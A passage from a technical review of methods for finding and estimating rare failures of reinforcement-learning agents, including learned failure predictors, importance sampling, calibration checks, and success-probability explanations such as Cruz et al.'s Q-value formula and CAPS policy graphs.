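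A graph also has many nodes, and each node's 95% bound can be wrong. Replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20 gives 95% confidence that the bounds on all of 20 nodes hold, but it raises the bound for the node with 60 runs from 4.9% to 9.5%. Solving the graph's equations helps somewhat, because the estimate for a rarely visited node then also uses data from its successors, but this relies on the Markov assumption.

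### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, one of the agents that Uesato and colleagues tested failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A network that learned only from the trained agent's failures would have needed far more episodes than the agent's training took. But the agent had failed much more often earlier in training, and the training log already contained those failures.

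The researchers therefore trained a network f on the log to predict the probability that the agent fails in an episode. Its inputs are the episode's starting condition (such as the shape of a race track), how far the agent's training had progressed, and how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the agent's actions. They used only the last 150,000 to 200,000 episodes, leaving out the beginning of the agent's training, when it failed very often.

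To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, depending on the task, and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. It repeats this until the agent fails. Evaluating the network uses almost no resources compared with running the agent.

The experiments covered two simulated tasks. In Driving, a car fails if it hits a wall. In Humanoid, a human-like body must stay standing and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. One baseline used random starting conditions, and the other replayed the conditions that had led to failures in training, most recent first. The table gives the median, over five agents, of the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure.

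| Task | Random starts | Replay of training failures | Learned predictor | Median saving over random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No failures found | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

On Humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replay did badly on Driving because the agent had trained on harder tracks than the test tracks. Fewer than 20 of the tracks it had failed on could occur in the test, and the agent now completed all of them.

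### Estimating the risk from reweighted runs

Deliberately choosing difficult starting conditions makes failures easier to find, but the resulting failure rate is far higher than in normal use. Uesato and colleagues correct it by importance sampling, which weights each run by how often its starting condition occurs in normal use relative to how often the method selects it.

Their method draws a starting condition x from the normal distribution and accepts it with probability f(x)^α, where α is usually 1/2. If it rejects x, it draws again. After n accepted runs, the estimate is

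P = (Z/n) Σ C(i) / f(x(i))^α,

where C(i) is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of f(x)^α over normal starting conditions. Calculating Z requires only the network. The estimate is right on average for any f that is above zero wherever the agent can fail. The square root gives the smallest variance if f is exact.

Suppose that 99% of starts are easy, with a failure probability of one in a million, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of 1%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 10,000. If f is exact, the method accepts easy starts with probability 0.001 and hard ones with probability 0.1, so about half of the accepted runs begin from a hard start. About 50 of 10,000 accepted runs fail, whereas plain counting would find about one failure in 10,000 runs. Z is 0.00199, so each failure from a hard start counts as 0.00199/0.1, or about 0.02 failures. The 50 failures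 therefore count as about one in 10,000 runs, which matches the overall probability.

On Driving, this method needed 750 runs to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain counting needed 11,000. On Humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. The method therefore needed about 14 times fewer runs on Driving and 34 times fewer on Humanoid. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to include every common way of failing.

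The method also helped to choose among 50 versions of the Humanoid agent from different points in training. In 500,000 test episodes in total, 36 of the 50 never failed, so plain counting gave no basis for choosing among them. The reweighted estimates led to a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

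### When weaker versions mislead

The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent failed in situations similar to those where the final one fails. Uesato and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the failure probability is a product g(x)h(θ), where g depends only on the starting condition and h only on the version θ of the agent. Earlier failures then provide plenty of data about g. For the final agent, h is hard to learn, but the method doesn't need it because h multiplies every prediction by the same factor. This factor doesn't change the order of the predictions, and it cancels out in the risk estimate because Z changes with it.

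A predictor can therefore be excellent at finding failures even if all its probabilities are ten times too high. A policy graph that showed those probabilities on its nodes would overstate the probability of failure tenfold.

If the final agent fails in a new way, the reweighted estimate can be badly wrong too. Suppose a further 1% of starts in the example also have a failure probability of 1%, but the predictor rates them as easy. The true overall probability is then about 2 in 10,000. Only about 50 of 10,000 accepted runs begin from one of these starts, and there is a 60% chance that none of them fails. In that case the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true value. If one does fail, it counts as two failures and the estimate rises to about 3 in 10,000. The method is still right on average, but a single evaluation usually gives a figure that is too low.

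Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain counting alongside the reweighted method and using the plain count if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the work, but it doesn't help if the failures that the reweighted method misses are too rare for plain counting to find.

Later tests on other agents gave mixed results. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) used the same method to select starts for agents that parked a car, controlled a walking humanoid and drove along a track. In 100 tests, it found about 13, 1 and 5 failures on average, respectively, while random starts found about one in each task. The improvement was statistically significant in all three tasks, but for the humanoid it was too small to show in the rounded averages. The predictors were also far from accurate. In the parking task, only 24% of the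 starts that the network classified as failures were actual failures, and it identified only 17% of all failures. A search that repeatedly changed the starts to raise the predicted risk found more failures, up to 27, 4 and 42 in the three tasks.

In a second experiment, Biagiola and Tonella trained the agents in easier environments. The agents largely overcame their earlier weaknesses, and replaying their training failures produced only one or two failures per 100 tests. A network that predicted how close an agent would come to failing, such as how far a car would stray from the centre of the road, was more useful because near misses provide information even when failures are scarce. A search guided by this network found 3, 12 and 10 failures.

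*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how outdated a training log can be by rerunning logged starting conditions with the final agents in three similar tasks. The outcome changed in 2% of cases for parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for driving. Chance may explain some of these changes, but in parking about 60% of the recorded failures became successes. A small share of changed outcomes can therefore affect most of the failures a predictor learns from.

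*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a study of language-model agents, found that failures were harder to predict for stronger models. If the same holds for learned control policies, a predictor will be less accurate on the final version of a policy than on earlier, weaker versions.

### Predicting failure from the first steps

*CoachNet* (Amirloo Abolfathi, Yadmellat and colleagues, 2021) used a failure predictor to improve training. The network, also called CoachNet, receives the first five states of an episode and a number indicating how long the agent has been training. One part predicts the remaining states up to a fixed horizon of H steps, and another uses these predictions to estimate the probability of failure.

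An episode gets the label 1 if it ends before step H and 0 otherwise, so CoachNet estimates a bounded failure probability. This label suits walking tasks, where an episode ends early only if the agent falls. In a task with a goal, the same label would count a quick success as a failure.

After the first five steps of an episode, the agent continues with probability

min(f^α + μ, 1),

where f is CoachNet's prediction. Otherwise the episode stops and a new one begins. With α = 1 and μ = 0.1, an episode with a predicted failure probability of 80% continues 90% of the time, and one with 5% continues 15% of the time. The agent therefore spends less time on what it can already do. The constant μ gives every episode some chance of continuing, and the researchers gradually raised it to 1, which restores ordinary training.

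They tested CoachNet on three simulated walking robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Agents trained in this way had almost half as many failures in tests as agents with the same amount of ordinary training. CoachNet's predictions also separated failed runs from successful ones:

| Robot | Average prediction for failed runs | Average prediction for successful runs | Failure rate that would match the average prediction |
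|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.88 | 0.19 | 61% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.97 | 0.14 | 82% |
| Walker2D | 0.84 | 0.25 | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If the probabilities are right on average, the average prediction over all runs must equal the failure rate q. For Hopper, 0.88q + 0.19(1 − q) = q, so q is about 61%. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues write that failures were less common than successes in the data they collected, so the predictions were probably too high. They report no calibration check.

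The training data is a likely cause. To give the network enough examples of failure, the researchers kept the share of failures between 30% and 70%. A network that learns from such data will overestimate the risk in normal use. If the failed and successful runs were each selected at random, multiplying the predicted odds of failure, p/(1 − p), by the true overall odds and dividing by the overall odds in the training data corrects the estimate. For example, if half of the training runs failed but only 5% of normal runs do, a prediction of 80% has odds of 4, which become 4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.21. The corrected probability is about 17%.

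### Checking a predicted probability

A predictor needs to be tested on runs that were not used to train it. All states from one run must be on the same side of the split, because they share an outcome and the network could otherwise predict it by recognising the run. The test runs should come from the final agent, as outcomes from earlier versions may no longer apply.

One can check calibration by sorting the runs into bins by predicted probability and comparing each bin's average prediction with the share of its runs that failed. The following example has 1,000 held-out runs and, for simplicity, all runs in a bin have the same prediction. The intervals use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

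| Predicted failure probability | Runs | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.2% |
| 20% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 6.2% to 15.8% |
| 60% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 19% to 44% |

The predictor ranks the bins correctly, but its two higher predictions, 20% and 60%, are twice the observed rates. The confidence intervals for those rates exclude the predictions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the last bin had held only five runs, its interval would have been too wide to be very useful.

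The Brier score is the average of (f − C)², where f is the predicted probability of failure and C is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so lower is better. The predictor in the example scores 0.0457. Predicting the overall failure rate of 4.6% for every run would score 0.0439, so the predictor does worse than a constant even though it distinguishes risky runs from safe ones. Replacing its probabilities with the observed rates lowers the score to 0.0397, although a fair test of the new probabilities would need fresh runs.

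When failures are rare, even a constant prediction can have a low Brier score. If one run in 1,000 fails, always predicting a failure probability of zero gives a score of 0.001. A predictor's score therefore has to be compared with that of a constant prediction.

Very small failure probabilities still take many runs to check. If a bin has a predicted failure probability of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the true value is no higher. Uesato and colleagues used 5 million runs on Driving and 20 million on Humanoid to obtain reference values for their risk estimates, numbers that are feasible only in a simulator.

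### Rare failures in work of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies apply reweighting to more complex robots. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground, using a learned risk score to select difficult terrain more often. From about 120,000 weighted runs, they estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. At that rate, the same number of unweighted runs would have produced about 43 failures, while the weighted runs produced more than 600. After further training, the estimated rate was 1.47 in 10,000.

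The same group tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. Based on 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trials with a comparable spread, was only about 12. The intervals come from repeatedly redrawing the 50 trials at random, so they can't reflect a kind of failure that never occurred in those trials.

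Drawing some of the starts from the normal distribution helps guard against missed failures. If this share is 10%, the method selects every start at least a tenth as often as normal use would, and no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound, with high confidence, the failure probability over a set of starting states. Coverage is also a problem in work on language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion with a modified model that produces the rare event more often. They warn that the estimate can collapse if this model rarely or never produces some forms of the event.

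Xu and colleagues use the training log to learn a model that simulates the whole episode, instead of looking only at the starting condition. At each imagined step, the model predicts the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. To get the risk score, they multiply these two probabilities at each step, add up the products over the episode, and average the totals over several imagined episodes. With a budget of 50 real simulator runs, the best version of the model found on average 14.5 new failures in parking (versus 11.2 for the best competing predictor), 21.5 for the humanoid (versus 17.6) and 12.2 in driving (versus 6.8).

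Such a model can also estimate the remaining horizon. The rank correlation between imagined and real episode lengths was 0.74 for parking and 0.82 for driving, but only 0.23 for the humanoid, where 93% of episodes reached the time limit. However, both Xu and colleagues and He and colleagues oversample failures or rebalance the training data, as CoachNet did, and they use their risk scores only for ranking, not as calibrated probabilities.

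Other recent work calibrates warnings for robots that follow instructions, but often has too few runs to do so reliably. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its alarm thresholds using only successful runs, so it can offer a guarantee about false alarms but not about missed failures, though it predicted 91% of failures in tests. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sought guarantees for both early detection and false alarms. On a real robot, each experiment had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration. In at least half of them, that was too few to certify any pair of targets for early detection and false alarms.

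## Probability of success as an explanation, 2018 to 2022

Failure predictors like that of Uesato and colleagues help developers find an agent's weak points. In the same years, other researchers used similar probabilities to answer users' questions about single decisions, such as why a robot turned left. Many agents choose actions by their Q-values. An action's Q-value is the expected return from taking it now and following the agent's policy afterwards. Because Q-values are in reward units, they mean little to most users. "This action has a 74% chance of reaching the goal" is much easier to understand, but it helps only if the probability is accurate.

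### Explaining a policy by its consequences

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour by what is likely to happen next. Their method simulates the agent's next steps with a model of the environment. Classifiers then translate the simulated states and outcomes into terms such as "next to a trap" or "at the goal", and a template turns these into sentences.

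A user can also ask why the agent didn't behave differently. To answer, the method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user asked about, which produces a second policy. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the second policy gradually returns to the agent's own behaviour. The method then simulates both policies and reports the consequences that occur under only one of them.

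The method does not calculate a probability of success. In a random environment, it can follow the most probable transition at each step, which may hide a large risk. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance of ending in a trap, the most probable run reaches the goal, but about 65% of runs fail. Van der Waa and colleagues mention building a Markov chain from the simulations as an alternative.

In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for a small grid world with traps and a monster. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy over explanations of its next action, and they wanted ample information. The next action was often obvious in such a simple task, which may partly explain the first preference.

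### Three ways to obtain the probability

In *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019) already explained an agent's decisions with two numbers, the probability of success and the number of steps to the goal. The number of steps measures the time to success, not the remaining horizon. Both numbers describe individual actions rather than the nodes of a graph.

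*Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, 2023) gives an example from a three-by-four grid world. In one square, moving down has a Q-value of −0.181 and a 73.6% probability of success, while moving right has a Q-value of −0.411 and a 65.6% probability. Moving up or left has a Q-value of −0.998 and no chance of success. The agent can therefore answer that it moved down because this had a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal, and that it didn't move left because this had none.

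In *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues then compared three ways of obtaining the probability of success and no longer offered the number of steps as an explanation.

The memory-based method records how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and how many of those times were in episodes that reached the goal. The second count divided by the first is the probability of success. If the agent has turned left in a room 50 times, and 40 of those turns were in successful episodes, the probability is 80%. According to the paper, memory use grows with the number and length of the episodes. However, the published algorithm clears its list of steps at the start of each episode, so it seems to need to store only the two tables of counts and the current episode. Counting is still impractical when the state is a camera image, because the same image rarely occurs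 twice.

The learning-based method keeps a second table next to the Q-values, with an estimate P(s, a) of the probability of success for each state and action. After each step, it applies the update

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate, and φ is 1 if the step completed the task and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.3, for example, an estimate of 0.5 followed by a state and action with an estimate of 0.9 rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. There is no discounting. The update gradually solves the same one-step equation as the one for the failure probability f, with success in place of failure. In large tasks, a second neural network can replace the table.

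The introspection-based method needs no extra data, because it applies a formula to the Q-value:

P = (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1).

Here R is the reward for completing the task and σ is the probability that an action doesn't have its intended effect. The method sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With Q = 0.621, R = 1 and σ = 0, the formula gives 89.7%.

### How well the methods agree

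Cruz and colleagues tested the methods in three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot has to get from room 0 to a table in room 5 by one of two symmetrical routes. Each of the four rooms in between has an exit that ends the episode in failure. The second task is the same, except that 10% of moves go wrong. The third, in which a robot arm sorts six objects by colour using camera images, tested whether the formula works with a deep Q-network. The formula estimated that grabbing an object had a 59% chance of leading to a fully sorted table, and moving left 38%.

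In the two navigation tasks, the researchers treated the counts as the baseline. They trained 20 agents for 300 episodes and compared the average curves for the three actions available in room 0. As a control, they also added 20% random noise to the counts. The learned values and the formula both correlated strongly with the counts, though less so when moves could go wrong. A strong correlation is easy to achieve here, because every such curve rises as the agent learns. The mean squared errors for the second task are more informative:

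| Compared with counting | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| Formula | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| Counts with added noise | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

The square roots of these errors give a typical difference of about 13 percentage points for the learned value and 7 to 8 for the formula. For moving right, the learned value was slightly further from the counts than the noisy control.

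Room 0 is also an easy place to agree, since all three actions there lead to similar chances of success. In room 1, the robot gets closer to the table by moving right and leaves the building by moving left. Cruz and colleagues report these results for the second task:

| Room 1 | Moving right | Moving left |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 86.9% | 4.8% |
| Learned value | 93.8% | 14.6% |
| Formula | 85.9% | 22.7% |
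| Q-value, without any formula | 0.82 | 0.12 |

A move to the left takes the robot out of the building 90% of the time, so its chance of success is at most 10%. The learned value and the formula both exceed this limit, and the plain Q-value is closer to the count than either. The formula would give 49% for the average Q-value of 0.12. The published 22.7% is probably an average of the 20 agents' separate results, some of which were zero.

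### What counts from training measure

The counts are a questionable baseline because they describe the agent during training. In the first navigation task, every move has its intended effect, so an agent that takes the best actions after its first move always succeeds, whatever that first move is. Yet the counts for room 0 settled near a 90% success rate.

One reason is exploration. The agents chose actions by the softmax rule, which makes actions with higher Q-values more likely but gives no action a probability of zero. With the paper's settings and the Q-values for room 1, an agent moves right about 16 times for every time it moves left and fails. A finished robot that always takes the best action would not make these mistakes.

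The other reason is that the counts give early episodes as much weight as recent ones. Early in training, the agent often failed later in the episode for reasons unrelated to the action. These failures lower the estimates for rejected actions most, because the agent tries those actions mainly at the beginning. Suppose that two actions both led to success 30% of the time early in training and both do so 90% of the time now. The agent tried each of them 40 times early on, and since then it has taken its preferred action 360 times and the other only 10 times. The counts give the preferred action (12 + 324)/400 = 84% and the other (12 + 9)/50 = 42%. An explanation based on them would imply that the agent's choice doubled its chance of success, although the choice makes no difference.

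The learned value does give less weight to older results. With α = 0.3, ten updates reduce the weight of everything before them to about 3%, so the rejected action in the example would have an average estimate of about 88%. But the learned value is also noisy. If an action ends the episode at once and succeeds 90% of the time, its estimate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, however long training lasts. A smaller learning rate would reduce the noise, but older results would then lose their influence more slowly.

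In the second task, the learned values for room 0 ended slightly higher than the counts, perhaps because the counts still include the early failures. If so, part of the learned values' apparent error in the comparison is an error in the counts. Cruz and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of discounting, which makes the agent more far-sighted, but this is less likely because the counts aren't discounted either.

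A cleaner baseline would be to stop training, make the agent take the action in question, let the final policy continue from there, and count the outcomes over many runs. These runs would also allow a calibration check, which a comparison with training counts can't replace.

### One number for distance and chance

The formula has a deeper problem, which follows from its derivation. Cruz and colleagues start from an agent that receives a single reward R at the end of the task. If the reward is n steps away, discounting reduces its value to

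Q ≈ R γⁿ, so that n ≈ log_γ(Q/R).

This recovers the distance correctly if success is certain. The next step turns the distance into a probability. Without the noise term σ, it is

P = 1 + n / (2 log_γ 10).

For γ = 0.9, the logarithm is about −21.9, so P is about 1 − n/43.7, and each additional step lowers P by 2.3 percentage points. If the agent is certain to succeed in ten steps, P is therefore 77%, and if it is certain to succeed in 44 or more steps, P is zero. P also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, P at ten steps is 98%, although the agent's chance of success is 100% in both cases.

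If success isn't certain, the Q-value mixes distance and chance. For an agent that succeeds with probability g after exactly n steps, and otherwise receives nothing,

Q/R = g γⁿ.

A single Q-value cannot determine both the probability of success and the number of steps remaining. With γ = 0.99, a Q-value of about 0.5 can result from certain success 69 steps away, a 75% chance of success 40 steps away, or a 50% chance of immediate success. The formula gives 85% for all three, and any other calculation that uses only the Q-value and R would also give them the same answer.

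With γ = 0.9, the errors go in both directions:

| Situation | True chance of success | Q/R | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success in 10 steps | 100% | 0.35 | 77% |
| Certain success in 44 steps | 100% | 0.01 | 0% |
| Immediate success or failure, even odds | 50% | 0.50 | 85% |
| Immediate success or failure, 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 50% |

The formula ranks the coin flip above certain success in ten steps. The agent also prefers the coin flip, because its training rewards speed as well as success. The formula never gives a lower result for a higher Q-value, so the action with the highest Q-value always appears to have the best chance of success. A user who asks why the agent took a risky shortcut would hear that the shortcut was the safest option. The user could see from the true probabilities that the agent gave up some safety for speed.

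Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that when a task has several optimal policies, one can't always work out from the Q-values which future the agent expects. In their example, two routes both end in a reward of 2, so the first step of each has the same Q-value. They concluded that the information has to be collected during training. Their method learns a table of expected visits to each later state and action, discounted in the same way as the Q-values and updated at the same time. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the exact Q-value if this table and the Q-table both start at zero. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

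Without discounting, this table would serve as the fundamental matrix N and give the remaining horizon. But the table reflects what the agent learned, which may differ from what happens. In blackjack, an agent trained on too little data overestimated its chance of going over 21 and stopped drawing cards too early. Comparing its table with simulated games revealed the mistake.

### When the formula is good enough

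Cruz and colleagues present the formula as a practical approximation. They chose the base-10 logarithm because its curve fits the results of the other two methods, and they halved and shifted it to bring the values into a plausible range. The method needs no additional memory or training and works for any agent that learns Q-values, including one that sees only images. In an early version of the paper, they limited all three methods to tasks where the whole reward comes at the end.

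The approximation works best if the agent faces a similar small risk at every step, because distance is then a fair guide to danger. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and each step has a 3% chance of failure. For a goal five steps away, the true chance of success is 86% and the formula gives 85%. For ten steps, the figures are 74% and 71%. The navigation task is roughly like this during training, since an exploring robot can wander out of any of the four middle rooms. The fit would be worse with a different discount factor or risk per step, or if all the danger lay in one place, such as a narrow bridge just before the goal. The formula is therefore best suited to short tasks with one final reward, no penalties and evenly spread risk, and even then it needs checking against real runs.

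Later studies used the formula outside these conditions. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021), Ayala, Cruz and colleagues applied it to the Atari game Space Invaders, in which the agent earns points for each alien ship it destroys. Because the game has no single final reward, they set R to the highest reward in any one step. All nine of their agents learned to destroy the whole swarm of ships, yet the formula gave every action from the initial state a success probability of about 68%.

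It is unclear what this 68% refers to, because the Q-value adds up points from many ships, and dividing it by the largest single reward doesn't give the discounted chance of any particular event. The published figures fit R = 30, the points for a ship in the top row. A bonus ship that appears at random is worth 200 points, and setting R to 200 would turn 68% into 27%. Ayala and colleagues found the probabilities too similar to explain why the agent preferred one action to another, and suggested that the agent might be able to complete the task after any first action.

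The logarithm also requires positive Q-values. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox, with penalties for flying away from it, running out of time or trying to leave the area. Some Q-values were negative, so they rescaled the Q-values in each state to run from just above zero to just under R. For a position near one corner, for example, they give a 97% chance of success for moving left and 88% for moving right, towards the edge.

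After this rescaling, the highest Q-value observed in a state becomes a probability of almost 100%, whether or not the agent can do the task. If the Q-values in a state ranged from −100 to −50, an action with a value of −50 would get nearly 100% and one with −75 would get 85%. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that failed to learn may still show high probabilities of success.

### What users made of the percentages

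Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, asked people recruited online to rate explanations of robot actions. They excluded participants who finished in under five minutes, which left 183 of 228. Each participant saw eight actions from four scenarios: a grid world, the navigation task, the sorting task and a real robot that moved between sections of a floor. For each action, the participant received at random either an explanation with a Q-value or one with a probability of success, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10. In the navigation task, for example, one explanation for moving right was "because it has a Q-value of 0.621", and the other was an 89.7% probability of reaching the table.

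| Self-rated expertise in machine learning | Participants | Mean rating with Q-values | Mean rating with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 2) | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (8 to 10) | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The statistical tests compared each set of ratings with the scale's midpoint of 5, rather than comparing the sets with each other. But for all eight actions, explanations with Q-values scored significantly below 5 and those with probabilities scored significantly above it, so the overall preference is clear. The small difference among the experts is less certain. For people without expertise, a bare Q-value is a very weak alternative, and the study didn't compare the percentages with a plain sentence such as "this is the shortest safe route".

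Participants with little expertise rated explanations that used probabilities slightly higher when the robot compared its action with another one (7.88) than when it explained the action alone (7.25). Experts preferred the explanation of the action alone. Comparisons may not improve understanding, even for people who prefer them. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) studied explanations of whole policies. They found that complete descriptions were generally more effective than comparisons with a known policy when the descriptions were the same length or shorter, and no less effective when they were longer.

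Participants in the 2022 evaluation could not tell whether a percentage was right. The 89.7% came from applying the formula to a Q-value of 0.621, and a reader would have no reason to rate it lower if the robot in fact always reached the table. The researchers did not measure trust or test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the robot's behaviour. In their 2020 paper, Cruz and colleagues had warned that a plausible but incorrect explanation could create unjustified trust and expose people to danger.

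## Both numbers on one graph: CAPS in 2023

Cruz and colleagues explained single actions by their chance of success. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extended CAPS so that every node of a policy graph has both a failure probability (FP) and a number of remaining steps (TS, for timesteps).

CAPS still builds the graph as it did in 2022, from fewer than 500 recorded timesteps. The new numbers are meant to answer "why" and "why not" questions. The edges show which action the agent takes in a node and where it leads, but why the agent prefers that action depends on where the alternatives would have led. Liu and colleagues therefore force the agent to take a different action in certain states and compare the resulting TS and FP with the usual values.

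### How CAPS obtains TS and FP

TS is the expected number of steps the agent still needs to finish the task. Liu and colleagues calculate it from the recorded runs but give no formula. The natural one is an average over the visits to a node. If the agent needed 40, 47 and 54 more steps after three visits, TS would be 47.

To estimate FP, the researchers define g(s) as the probability that the agent fails within the next H timesteps from state s. They collect about 100,000 samples, each pairing a state with its value of g, and train a neural network with two fully connected layers of 64 units to predict g from the state. A node's FP is the average prediction for the states in that node. The network is small, and for Mountain Car, where a state is a position and a velocity, it would have about 4,400 adjustable weights.

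Liu and colleagues write that they follow CoachNet's methodology, but their network receives a single state instead of the start of an episode, so it can estimate the risk at any point in a run.

CAPS calculates neither number from the edge probabilities. This avoids one of the grouping errors described earlier, where two nodes get the same risk merely because both lead to the same third node. It also means the edge probabilities can be used to check the FPs. If the grouping is harmless, the network is accurate and H is long, a node's FP should be close to the average FP of the nodes that follow it, weighted by the edge probabilities. In this average, a direct transition to failure counts as 100% and one to success as 0%. A large gap would point to a problem with the grouping or the network. Liu and colleagues don't report such a check.

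### Critical states

CAPS forces alternative actions only in nodes that it classes as critical. The idea comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018). *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* argued that a user doesn't need to know what a robot would do in every state, because in most states the outcome is similar whatever the robot does next. A car on an empty highway can speed up a little or turn slightly without consequences, but a car has to slow down at once if the vehicle in front slams on its brakes.

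Huang and colleagues proposed two ways to find critical states. The first selects states in which the entropy of the policy's action probabilities is below a threshold t. The second uses Q-values and selects states where

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t,

with the maximum and the mean taken over all actions. This difference is the expected loss from choosing one action at random instead of the best one. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 8, the difference is 1. If they have 10, −50 and −60, it is about 43.

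Low entropy indicates a critical state only if the policy acts randomly where the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this and can produce a nearly deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used Soft Actor-Critic, a training algorithm that rewards entropy as well as success. Even then, they found the Q-value method more reliable, because quirks of the environment can let a policy raise its entropy without changing its behavior. For example, if the environment limits steering commands to a maximum value, the policy can vary its commands above that value without changing what the car does.

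For deterministic agents, CAPS replaces entropy with the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. Important choices have low entropy but a large Q-value gap, so the ranking has to be reversed for these agents, which the paper doesn't mention. CAPS also has no fixed threshold. It always marks 10% of the nodes as critical, even in a task where no single choice matters much.

*CARL* (2025), which presents a method that concentrates training on critical states, found the opposite relationship between entropy and importance. Action entropy was clearly higher in critical states than in others, which the paper attributes to important decisions often being hard, with several plausible options. Both findings may be right for their own agents. A policy will have low entropy in a critical state if it has learned that only one action works, but it may have high entropy if it has not yet learned which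 action works. The CAPS rule would find the first kind of state and miss the second, which is probably more dangerous.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that measures of this kind have unknown error rates. They defined the true criticality of a moment t as the expected loss of reward if the agent's next n actions are random:

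c(t, n) = E[R under the policy] − E[R with n random actions, then the policy],

where R is the discounted reward from t onwards. A simulator that can return to a saved state makes this easy to estimate. It runs the episode on from t with the normal policy, then many times with n random actions first, and the difference between the average rewards is the estimate.

This is too slow to do while an agent is operating. Grushin and colleagues therefore measured how true criticality relates to a quick measure based on the agent's action preferences, and used the relationship to derive a safety margin. The margin is the number of random actions the agent can take while its loss stays, with high confidence, within a chosen tolerance. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of one agent's losses. Even an inaccurate measure can therefore direct a supervisor's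 attention well if someone has compared it with simulations. Liu and colleagues did not make this comparison for their critical nodes.

### What happens after a different action

To answer a "why not" question, CAPS places the agent in a critical state, forces it to take an action a′ instead of its usual action a, and then lets it follow its policy again. In terms of the one-step equations, the horizon after the forced action is

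h(s, a′) = 1 + Σ p(s′|s, a′) h(s′),

and the failure probability follows in the same way. Suppose that an agent walking near a cliff usually takes a route with a TS of 14 and an FP of 0%, and that stepping towards the edge would give 10 and 5%. The answer to "why not take the shorter route?" is then that it saves four steps but adds a 5% risk of falling. The formula that Cruz and colleagues applied to Q-values could not show such a trade-off, because it turned distance and risk into a single percentage.

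The comparison is less reliable when the forced action leads to states the agent seldom visits. If the network was trained only on the agent's normal runs, its training data contains few of these states, so its predictions there are mostly extrapolation. Running the simulation many times after each forced action and counting the failures would avoid this problem.

A single forced action may also be too short to matter. In *Mountain Car*, one step of acceleration changes the car's velocity by 0.001, and the maximum velocity is 0.07, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. If the agent accelerates for one step where it would normally coast and then returns to its policy, TS and FP will usually barely change, even in a state where the general strategy matters a great deal, so a user could wrongly conclude that the agent's choice is unimportant. The definition by Grushin and colleagues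 addresses this by changing n actions in a row.

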